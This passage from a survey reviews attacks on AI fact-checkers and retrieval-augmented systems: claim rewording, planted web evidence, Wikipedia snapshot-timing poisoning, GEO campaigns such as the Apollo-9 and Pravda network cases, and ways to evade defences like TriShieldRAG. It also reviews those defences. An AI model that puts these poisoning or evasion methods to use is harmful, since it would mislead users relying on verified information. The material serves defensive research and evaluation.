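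Without a justification, readers can't tell whether a verdict rests on a court record or an anonymous post. Abdelnabi and Fritz argue that people should be able to inspect the evidence behind a verdict, partly because they expect automated fact-checkers to work alongside human experts. They warn that planted evidence could deceive those experts, and that camouflaging evidence could leave the experts with nothing useful to inspect. They did not test either effect on people, so nobody can yet compare the attacks that a justification helps readers catch with those it helps attackers prepare.

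The present evidence favors publishing justifications and sources over hiding them. Publishing scores and full reasoning traces is harder to justify, because an attacker can use them to see how close a failed attempt came, while most readers need only the evidence and a short explanation. The case for hiding justifications and sources could be stronger when the corpus is closely moderated, because an attacker might get only a few passages past the moderators and would gain most from knowing where to use them.

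## Which of these attackers exist outside the laboratory?

*DECEIVE-AFC* rewords claims on the assumption that attackers can rarely control the evidence a system finds on the open web. Other researchers, and a few journalists, have found that putting text there is easy. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the ability to change what a newspaper has published, which few people have, with the ability to publish a new page on the same subject, which almost anyone has.

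### An attacker who controls only the claim

The attacker in *DECEIVE-AFC* sees only the target system's inputs and outputs, and knows nothing about its models or its sources of evidence. Before the attack, the attacker revises the claim until a surrogate fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web, gets it wrong. The new wording must keep the claim's factual content. The system's justification must also stay relevant to the claim, since an irrelevant one would alert a human reader.

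The researchers tested the attack on 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, a fact-checking dataset. It lowered DEFAME's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%. It also lowered the accuracy of two other systems that search the web, HiSS from 77.5% to 61.9% and LEMMA from 66.1% to 51.1%. Simpler attacks that misspell words or swap characters did less damage, and the strongest of them lowered DEFAME's accuracy to 70.6%.

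Some of the drop may come from small changes in meaning. While revising a claim, the attacker required the old and new versions to imply each other. But for the final scoring, the researchers required only that the versions not contradict each other, and had people check the doubtful cases.

This threat model also makes the demanding assumption that the attacker controls the exact wording that reaches the fact-checker. The author of a social media post can do that if the system reads the post directly, but not if a reader types in the claim from memory. Planted evidence is less fragile. In tests by Abdelnabi and Fritz and by He and colleagues, it kept most of its effect when the claim's wording changed.

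The objection to evidence attacks is strongest for camouflaging, which requires changing pages that belong to other people. Planting evidence requires only a website that search engines index, or an account on a site where users write the content.

### The cost of writing to a public collection

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little skill or money could get false material into the large datasets that developers use to train models.

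The first exploits datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different content from the old address. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures, for about $60. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this to two of the datasets and found none. A fact-checker that keeps a list of trusted sites would face a similar risk if one of those domains changed hands.

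The second concerns Wikipedia. Its editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random moment will rarely end up in anyone's dataset. But most developers use snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The copying process takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article. If it copies the article at time *t*, and editors need a time Δ to notice and revert a false edit, then an edit made at time *s* enters the snapshot when

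*t* − Δ ≤ *s* ≤ *t*

Editors can later correct the live article, but the snapshot keeps the false version. The attacker needs to know the copying schedule, which is public, but nothing about the models that will use the data.

These results apply to collected datasets, not live search. A fact-checker that uses the current article would retrieve the false edit only during the few minutes before someone reverts it. KGAT is closer to the case Carlini and colleagues studied, because its corpus is a Wikipedia snapshot. A false sentence in that corpus would remain available as evidence for as long as the operator used the snapshot.

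A patient Wikipedia editor may not need to time edits well. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to edit Wikipedia, as well as to write blog posts and comments. Paid editors can write text that other editors are likely to leave in place, such as a slanted sentence with a plausible source, but they need to understand the site's rules and the habits of its regular editors. None of the threat models compared earlier includes this knowledge, although it may determine whether planted text lasts long enough for a fact-checker to retrieve it.

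### A hot-dog champion and an imaginary watch

In 2026, journalists showed on the live web that planted pages could change chatbots' answers. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain describes a test for the BBC in which he posted an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put him first and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site gets little traffic.

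Germain's article took 20 minutes to write. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating its claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain did not need to know how any of these systems worked, but he chose an unusually easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, so his page had almost no competition.

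The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV chose a harder subject, smartwatches, where false pages must compete with many genuine ones. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes how an industry insider working for the broadcaster invented a smartwatch called the Apollo-9, with false specifications, customer reviews and expert endorsements. Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the watch. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it to users who had not mentioned it. Despite the competition, no genuine page could have criticised the Apollo-9, because it did not exist.

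The insider used software sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform. Its developers work in generative engine optimisation, or GEO, which covers techniques for influencing which pages AI systems retrieve and what they recommend. An attacker can therefore buy some of the knowledge that attackers in laboratory studies must acquire themselves. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2026) notes that GEO has a benign form, and cites a forecast that the market will be worth $7.3 billion by 2031. It also describes abuse in financial markets, where investors increasingly ask chatbots instead of reading company filings.

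Neither test shows how often such attempts fail. The larger experiment by Guerra and colleagues is a better guide. Most answers in that experiment did not include the planted page.

### The Pravda network

The best-known organised campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 (quoted in Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*). Some researchers believe the network is aimed mainly at AI systems, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". The false stories could reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search, but only the web search route counts as planting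 evidence in the sense used here.

Auditors disagree about how often chatbots repeat these stories. The table compares five audits, some of which cover other Russian sources as well.

| Audit | Questions | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims, most of them obscure | 416 answers | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
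| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian group | 3,000 answers | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 answers | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

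Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that warned about a false claim together with answers that endorsed it. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from two countries. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, only four used it to support a false claim. Fourteen of the 34 came from NewsGuard's questions and the other 20 from questions written to match very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

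The highest figure in the table comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. An answer counts as repeating a claim even if it attributes the claim to someone or questions it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all the answers counted.

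One of the auditors' questions was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes. The auditors asked Mistral the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. In a fact-checker, Claude's answer would probably become a verdict of Not Enough Information, while Mistral's "yes" would become a false verdict of Supported.

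For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports, and to put them to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it. Greene and Shapiro attribute the high figures reported earlier mainly to small samples.

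Sample size can't explain everything, because an audit by the think tank Demos was also fairly large. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the group's claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. The choice of topic probably matters as much as the number of questions. In an audit of four chatbots, the research organisation ISD found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources for questions about peace talks as for questions about Ukrainian refugees.

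For fact-checking, the audits that used obscure claims are probably more relevant than those that used ordinary questions. People submit a claim to a fact-checker because they doubt it, and a claim taken from a Pravda story will match that story closely. If so, the low rates that Greene and Shapiro found for everyday questions understate the risk. But a system that has to weigh evidence and return a verdict may be more careful than a chatbot giving a quick answer.

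Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is data voids rather than deliberate manipulation. But a campaign can fill a void on purpose. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, spreads a false story through many fringe outlets until the same terms recur across the web and search results contain little else. A fact-checker that retrieves such a page faces the same problem whether or not the page's publisher had AI systems in mind.

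To exploit a void, a campaign mainly needs to know which subjects reputable outlets have ignored. Its advantage over a lone publisher is that it has more sites. In one test, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (13 compared with 10). The sample is too small to show whether the list affected agreement, but one possible explanation is that the same stories had already spread to sites not on the list.

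### Layered poisoning based on real cases

The Apollo-9 broadcast was one inspiration for *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), by Bi, Wang and colleagues. They collected real cases of GEO manipulation, sorted the methods by type, and had a language model write false pages that followed the same patterns. About half the pages were new, and the rest were altered copies of real ones.

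The pages promoted 154 invented brands in eight product categories, such as sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes. Bi and colleagues wrote about each brand at three levels of sophistication:

- At level 1, a page simply asserts the false claim, usually in a personal or community post.
- At level 2, the claim appears inside a plausible guide, ranking or review that also contains some true information.
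- At level 3, several kinds of page seem to confirm one another, with ratings, certifications, reports and customer feedback.

Each brand had an average of five false pages at every level, so the attacker planted about the same amount of text each time and only the presentation of the claim changed. Bi and colleagues added the 770 false pages for one level at a time to 72,039 real pages, so false pages made up about 1% of the collection. They gave ten language models 120 questions. Half asked for a recommendation or comparison and half asked the model to verify something, which makes the test closer to fact-checking than most work on product recommendations. The models could search for up to ten rounds and had to open a page to read it.

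The table shows how often the final answer endorsed an invented brand, among runs in which the model had seen a false page naming that brand. Even a weak recommendation, such as calling the brand worth considering, counted as an endorsement. The "cautious" instructions told the model to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for independent confirmation.

| Model | Instructions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
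|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | Standard | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| Average of ten models | Cautious | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cautious | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cautious | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Cautious | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

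The more elaborate pages worked better on average, but not against every model. Kimi K3 with standard instructions endorsed the brands most often at level 1. The cautious instructions helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 a good deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models with cautious instructions obtained new, independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs at each level, compared with about 2% under standard instructions. Yet they endorsed more brands at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1. Bi and colleagues attribute this to a "corroboration trap", in which a model is less likely to dismiss a claim when several sources seem to support it. An attacker can set this trap without knowing anything about the model, but needs enough sites or accounts to make the sources look separate.

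As with the Apollo-9, the models had no genuine pages about the invented brands to set against the false ones.

Luo and colleagues found much weaker effects in their own experiment, which ran 3,520 research tasks in an offline test environment. Ordinary GEO pages almost never made the attacker's product an agent's top choice, but pages that introduced an invented standard for comparing products did so in 16% to 28% of reports. The effects may look weaker partly because becoming the top choice is harder than getting a favourable mention.

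### Live web or test collection?

Real attackers have to get a page indexed and ranked, but most of these experiments skip that step. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks on AI search and research agents and defences against them, and found that none had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. The table shows where the false text was in the main experiments on systems that search the web.

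| Test | Location of the false text | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Germain | Live web | Gemini, AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Claude |
| CCTV | Live web | Several chatbots |
| Guerra and colleagues | Live web | ChatGPT, Gemini, Sonar Pro |
| Choi and colleagues | Live web in one test, offline collections in others | ChatGPT and Perplexity on the live web |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Search excerpts, altered before the agent received them | Three open-source research agents |
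| He and colleagues | Fixed store of pages for each claim | DEFAME, InFact |
| *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* | Saved copies of real search results | 13 language models |
| Bi and colleagues | Closed collection of web pages | Ten language models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Documents available to the agents' search tools | DeerFlow and WebThinker, among others |

None of the live tests used a dedicated fact-checker, and most of the falsehoods in them were harmless inventions. Researchers have good reason not to publish more serious ones, because other people might find and believe them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, kept their false documents offline for this reason.

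Inserting documents directly is still useful because it shows what happens once false text gets through. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) adds false content to real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Any change in the answer must therefore come from the manipulation and not from a change in the web. Zhu and colleagues gave research agents a single credible-looking false document per task, and the share of reports that adopted its conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Adding more documents or changing their position in the search results made little consistent difference.

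Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five search-enabled models had all identified as misleading when asked to check them directly. Agents still adopted these documents' conclusions while working on a longer report. A fact-checker's task is more like the direct check than the report, so such documents might mislead a fact-checker less often than they misled these agents.

These success rates all apply only once the system can retrieve the attacker's text. To estimate the risk from a real publisher, we would have to multiply them by the chance that the publisher's text becomes retrievable, and nobody has measured both numbers for a fact-checker on the live web.

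### What each kind of attacker has

The documented attackers mostly had write access and little technical knowledge. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them computed gradients, trained a surrogate verifier or collected labelled claims, though an organised campaign could do all of this in private.

Someone with a copy of an open-source fact-checker such as DEFAME can test planted text on it as often as they like. The copy does not let them add text to the corpus that another operator's system searches, but they can do that by publishing web pages. Well-informed attackers like those in laboratory studies are therefore plausible, even though the known cases involve cruder methods.

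An insider could have both knowledge and access from the start. An employee who can edit the evidence store could also camouflage evidence, which outsiders can rarely do on the open web. But that employee might also be able to change the verdict itself, and would then have little reason to tamper with the evidence. An insider at a supplier may be a greater concern, because someone who controls a search service could alter the results many fact-checkers receive. Luo and colleagues found no study of this kind of attacker among the 34 they reviewed.

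The table gives a rough judgement of what each type of attacker would have, based on these cases and the access that normally comes with each role.

| Attacker | Retriever and verifier | Labelled data | Corpus and claim | System outputs | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web publisher | Unknown, unless the operator names them | Public datasets only | Can see search results; knows a claim they invented | Whatever the public can see | Can add pages, but search engines may ignore them |
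| Wiki editor | Usually unknown | Public datasets only | Can read every article and its history; may not know the claim's wording | Whatever the public can see | Can add or replace text until another editor reverts it |
| Organised campaign | Usually unknown; can buy tools or build surrogates | Could pay people to label a similar sample | Can look for poorly covered topics; knows its own claims | Can submit many queries if the system is public | Can add pages on many sites and use many accounts |
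| Insider at the fact-checker | May have white-box access | May have the defender's own data | May see the stored evidence and submitted claims | May see scores and logs as well as answers | May be able to add, replace or delete stored evidence |
| Insider at a search supplier | May know the search ranking; verifier usually unknown | Public datasets only | Can see the system's searches and the results it receives | Whatever the public can see | May be able to add, replace or remove search results |
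| Holder of an open-source copy | Knows the design, and the parameters if they are public | Has the training data if it is public | Can read a public corpus; may not know which claims others will check | Unlimited answers from their own copy | None from the copy itself |

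## Which attacker should a defence be tested against?

Anyone who tests a defence has to decide what the attacker knows about the fact-checker and whether they know how the defence works. Many published tests assume the attacker is unaware of the defence. In one system, an attacker who knew about the defence succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 1% for one who didn't.

### Kerckhoffs' principle

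The 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. Security researchers now apply the idea beyond ciphers and assume that attackers know a system's design. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) cite the principle as a reason to consider attackers who have the retriever's parameters.

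The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because a fact-checker has no obvious key. Its retriever, verifier and filters are all part of the design, and an operator can't replace them every day.

The alternative is to test against the attackers a defence is likely to face. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, who built the defence *TriShieldRAG*, left out white-box attackers because computing gradients through a retriever takes far more access than editing a shared wiki. The documented campaigns also seem to have needed little technical knowledge. A defence designed for the worst case may cost more to run or make more mistakes on clean evidence, so an operator may reasonably prefer one that stops the simple attacks that actually happen.

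However, a likely attacker is easy to underestimate. As Mohanty and colleagues recount, Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs by designing attacks against each one. Athalye and colleagues later found that seven of nine defences accepted at one conference worked mainly by obscuring the gradients that attackers use. These defences also failed against tailored attacks.

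### What a test can establish

Suppose a weaker attacker can plant any text in a set *W*, and a stronger attacker can plant any text in a larger set *S* that includes all of *W*. If *L*(*p*) is the harm done by planting *p*, then

max *L*(*p*) over *W* ≤ max *L*(*p*) over *S*

A defence that limits the stronger attacker's best attack also limits the weaker attacker's best attack. But a test measures the defence only against the attack that the researchers ran, which may be far from the best. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that a poor attack makes a defence look safer than it is.

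In the reranking experiments by Yang and colleagues, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG did worse than the black-box version. A white-box attacker could have used the black-box text, but the test didn't include that option. Someone who tested only the white-box version would have underestimated the risk from an attacker who knows less.

The inequality also fails if the weaker attacker can do something the stronger one can't. Testing a defence against a white-box attacker who can only add documents doesn't show how it would handle an ignorant insider who can edit them. Mohanty and colleagues describe an insider who changes a tax deduction in an official document from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit barely changes the document's embedding, so a filter that looks for unusual embeddings would miss it, even if the filter worked well against optimised text.

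Testing a defence against a weak attacker is most informative when the defence fails, because the failure shows that almost anyone could break it. If the defence succeeds, the test shows only that it can stop that attack and others much like it.

### An attacker who knows the training claims

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir chose an attacker who knows the fact-checker's architectures and training claims but nothing about its defences. The attacker plants five fluent false sentences for each training claim.

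They used two datasets of real claims with evidence from web reports. RAWFC has three verdicts and about 248,000 evidence sentences, while LIAR-RAW has six verdicts and about 627,000. The false sentences made up 3.1% of the contaminated RAWFC collection and 7.4% of LIAR-RAW's. The retriever used either Nomic or Qwen2 as its embedding model, and the verifier was a trained classifier based on the language model DeBERTa.

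The table shows the relative fall in F1, which is the drop divided by the score without contamination. The figures in brackets show what share of the evidence retrieved for the training claims was planted.

| Dataset | Embedding model | 3 sentences retrieved | 5 sentences retrieved | 10 sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC | Nomic | 8.9% (15.7%) | 1.1% (9.9%) | 8.0% (6.8%) |
| RAWFC | Qwen2 | 15.2% (8.1%) | 4.6% (11.6%) | 12.3% (17.4%) |
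| LIAR-RAW | Nomic | 11.9% (16.7%) | 30.0% (23.6%) | 39.0% (33.0%) |
| LIAR-RAW | Qwen2 | 24.0% (17.4%) | 40.3% (25.1%) | 46.9% (35.2%) |

The largest loss, 46.9%, is a fall in F1 from 0.280 to 0.148. Random guessing among six equally common verdicts would score about 0.17, so the verifier wasn't very good before contamination and was probably no better than chance afterwards.

Every result in the table comes from a single random seed, and Qazi and colleagues warn against comparing individual cells. They later ran a similar test with five seeds. On LIAR-RAW, the average loss was 48% to 50%, so the large effect there seems reliable. On RAWFC, it was about 7%, which is roughly the size of the variation between seeds.

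The attacker contaminated only the training evidence, so these results don't show what happens when a fact-checker retrieves planted evidence for a new claim. The damage may have occurred because false claims came with planted support during training, while true claims came with planted denials. The verifier could have learned to treat supporting evidence as a sign that a claim is false, which would mislead it on clean evidence, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

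The attack also requires write access before the defender trains the verifier. It wouldn't affect a general-purpose language model that the operator uses without further training.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar text

Qazi and colleagues also tested two existing filters. One of them, RAGDefender, looks for dense groups of similar texts, and its developers had reported a detection accuracy of 94%. In the new tests, it detected only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the filter also did little to restore the verifier's performance. One likely reason is that the five planted sentences attack each claim in different ways, so they resemble one another less than the repetitive text in many earlier attacks.

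Their own filter, GLAD, retrieves 20 sentences and keeps the ten that look least suspicious. It first measures how similar each sentence's embedding is to the others:

coherence(*i*) = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ), summed over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here *v*ᵢ is the embedding of sentence *i*, and *k* is 20. GLAD treats a sentence with low coherence as suspicious, because genuine evidence about a claim should be on the same subject and broadly consistent. It then groups the sentences by vocabulary into three clusters and treats the largest as genuine. It rates a sentence as more suspicious if its words are far from that cluster's or if it belongs to a small cluster. The final score weights the embeddings and the vocabulary equally.

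The table shows average F1 over five seeds and, in brackets, the share of planted sentences detected. TrustRAG, the other existing filter, splits the retrieved texts into two clusters and removes the smaller one.

| Dataset | Embedding model | Clean | Contaminated | RAGDefender | TrustRAG | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC | Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.507 (27%) | 0.545 (68%) | 0.570 (85%) |
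| RAWFC | Qwen2 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.533 (29%) | 0.563 (72%) | 0.563 (86%) |
| LIAR-RAW | Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.151 (35%) | 0.201 (55%) | 0.236 (72%) |
| LIAR-RAW | Qwen2 | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.137 (38%) | 0.226 (54%) | 0.239 (70%) |

On LIAR-RAW, GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the lost F1. Applying it to clean collections changed F1 by at most 0.012, so an operator could leave it on all the time.

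GLAD's detection rates are less impressive than they look, because a filter that discarded ten of the 20 sentences at random would catch half of the planted ones. The vocabulary signal alone caught 17% to 27%, which is worse than chance, while the embedding signal alone caught 57% to 78%. Combining the two signals still raised the rate to 70% to 86%, which Qazi and colleagues call unexpected.

They acknowledge that their attacker doesn't know about GLAD and that a single language model wrote all the false text. Someone who knew how GLAD works could use the same vocabulary as the genuine evidence.

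Detection also depends heavily on the attack when the target is an agent. In a test on DEFAME with planting at 1%, He and colleagues found that a filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 33.5% to 10.0%, but Fact2Fiction's only from 42.4% to 26.0%. PoisonedRAG's passages have very similar embeddings, which makes them easier to detect. Fact2Fiction spreads its passages over several sub-questions for another purpose, but this also makes them harder to detect.

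### Which attackers do published defences cover?

Two unrelated defences for question answering, both called RAGuard, show how much the choice of attacker varies. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude white-box gradient attacks. Their system answers the question with all the retrieved passages, then again with each passage removed in turn. It discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or reduces the model's uncertainty.

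The measured attack success rate on Natural Questions was only 3% to 10% without a defence and fell to zero in every defended test, but Kumar and colleagues say that zero is "not a guarantee". Even zero successes in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The method is also known to miss planted passages when two of them make the same false statement, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Their tests included at most one planted passage among those retrieved, whereas PoisonedRAG normally plants five.

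Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) present the other RAGuard in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. They deliberately chose an attacker with white-box access to the retriever. Their system retrieves three times as many texts as usual, splits each in half, and uses a language model to score how unnatural the wording of each half is. It removes a text if either half scores too high, if the two scores differ too much, or if the text is unusually similar to the question. With five PoisonedRAG texts planted per question, the system still answered 97% to 99.9% of questions correctly.

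The white-box attacker may have been easier to catch because HotFlip often makes the part of a text it optimises read unnaturally, and this filter screens for unnatural text. Cheng and colleagues also designed two attacks to evade the filter and report that it withstood both.

*TriShieldRAG* provides the clearest test of how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence. It screens documents as they enter the corpus, re-ranks those it retrieves by a trust score, and then queries three language models from different companies for an answer. The table shows attack success rates.

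| Dataset | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original PoisonedRAG text | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Same text without the copied question | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original PoisonedRAG text | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Same text without the copied question | 86% | 85% |

Nearly all the protection came from a rule that blocked documents containing the exact question. Once the attacker left the question out and gave each document an ordinary title, all 500 documents passed the screen. The attacker needed only a description of the defence, not any model's parameters.

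Mohanty and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that the defence gave no protection against this attacker, because an attacker facing an undefended system would have kept the question in the text. On Natural Questions, the better of the two attacks succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 62% with it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 89% and 85%.

| Defence | Does the attacker know the retriever's parameters? | Does the attacker know the defence? |
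|---|---|---|
| GLAD | No, only the architecture | No |
| RAGuard, by Kumar and colleagues | No | No |
| TriShieldRAG | No | In one test |
| FilterRAG, by Edemacu and colleagues | In one of two settings | No |
| RAGuard, by Cheng and colleagues | Yes | In two of the attacks |
| RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

Every defence should at least be tested against an attacker who has read its description, because this test needs no special access and can take very little effort. It may also be more realistic than a standard benchmark attack. People who publish false articles have little reason to copy a user's exact question into them, so ordinary propaganda could pass TriShieldRAG's screen by accident. White-box tests are worth adding when the operator uses public models, as long as the attacker may also use simpler methods.

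Tests should also vary the number of planted passages. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* calls for evaluations that account for the attacker's budget instead of reporting a single accuracy figure.

### Certified robustness

A certified defence limits the harm from a fixed number of planted passages, whatever the attacker knows. Xiang and colleagues allow the attacker to know the models' parameters, the corpus, the user's question and the defence itself. The attacker may write anything and place it anywhere in the search results, but can plant at most *m* of the *k* retrieved passages.

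The RobustRAG defence has the language model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage can corrupt only one answer. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, which suits fact-checking, where there are only a few possible verdicts.

Adding *m* passages can push out only the *m* lowest-ranked clean ones, so *k* − *m* clean passages are certain to remain. Let *v*₁ be the number of votes from these passages for the leading verdict, and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. The verdict cannot change if

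*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *m*

Suppose a fact-checker retrieves ten passages for a claim whose correct verdict is Refuted, and the attacker can plant two of them. Of the eight clean passages, those that don't address the claim count toward no verdict.

| Claim | Refuted | Supported | Abstain | Worst case after planting | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 to 3 | Yes |
| Barely covered | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 to 2 | No |

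An attacker who can replace passages is harder to stop. Each replacement could take a vote from the leading verdict and give it to the runner-up, so the lead among all *k* clean votes would have to exceed 2*m*.

Question answering needs a more complicated method because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords from the separate answers and keeps only the common ones. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, it answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. The remaining questions could not be proved safe, though they weren't necessarily vulnerable. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly, with no guarantee for any answer.

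RobustRAG's guarantee is narrow. Xiang and colleagues mainly consider one planted passage among ten, arguing that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results from a trusted search engine. When Cheng and colleagues planted five texts per question, RobustRAG answered only 53% to 63% correctly.

The guarantee also requires useful clean passages to outnumber the planted ones. It is therefore least likely to hold for false claims that no existing evidence directly contradicts, and Glockner and colleagues found many such claims.

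Reading passages separately also has a drawback, because the model can't combine facts from different sources. Grouping passages lets it combine some of them but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in pairs give five votes, so three planted passages in different pairs could control the result.

Researchers have since proposed several other guarantees:

- *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives each document a weight and repeatedly draws small sets of documents at random. If planted documents hold a share η of the total weight, a set of *n* documents is entirely clean with probability (1 − η)ⁿ. When η is 20%, that is 64% for two documents but only 33% for five.
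- *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) splits documents into fragments and takes a vote among different combinations of them during retrieval. Its guarantee depends on how many fragments of each document the attacker controls, so it offers little against someone who writes the whole page.
- *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from several small subsets of the retrieved texts. By default, its experiments plant 20% of eight texts, rounded down, which means one text.

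These guarantees all depend on the attacker's share of the evidence, not on the attacker being ignorant. An organised campaign with many websites can increase that share.

### Secrecy, source diversity and provenance

Keeping the retriever secret is useful as an extra obstacle, but not as the main defence. It can stop an attacker from using text optimised for that model, but it does little against fluent text about the claim. It also makes the system harder for outside researchers to check.

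Some defences need to keep less secret. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a separate model to identify documents that stand out from the rest, and guarantees its filtering only if most of the documents are genuine. It assumes that the attacker has no access to this model. The filter still worked when the attacker built an approximation of it, but *RAGSentinel* describes an attacker who can query the real filter as an open problem. The secret model resembles a cryptographic key only if the operator can replace it easily and attackers can't approximate it well. The random draws in ReliabilityRAG are more like a key, because the system can make new ones for every claim.

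Using diverse sources addresses the problem more directly, by making it harder for one publisher to supply most of the evidence. Mohanty and colleagues propose a quota on how many retrieved documents can come from one source, but haven't tested it. A quota would stop a single site from filling the evidence set, but would do less against the Pravda network, whose many sites could each count as a separate source. The fact-checker's operator would need to recognise sites that share an owner or copy each other's stories, and count them as one source.

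Several verifiers can all be misled if they read the same false evidence. TriShieldRAG uses three language models from different companies. When all five retrieved documents were planted, the models agreed almost completely, with an average agreement score of 0.96, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

Provenance, the record of where a document came from, could help a system give less weight to unknown publishers. TriShieldRAG's trust score includes provenance, but the experiment labelled the planted documents as poisoned, which made the task unrealistically easy. Even with this help, when four of the five retrieved documents were planted, a planted document had the highest trust score for 32% of Natural Questions queries.

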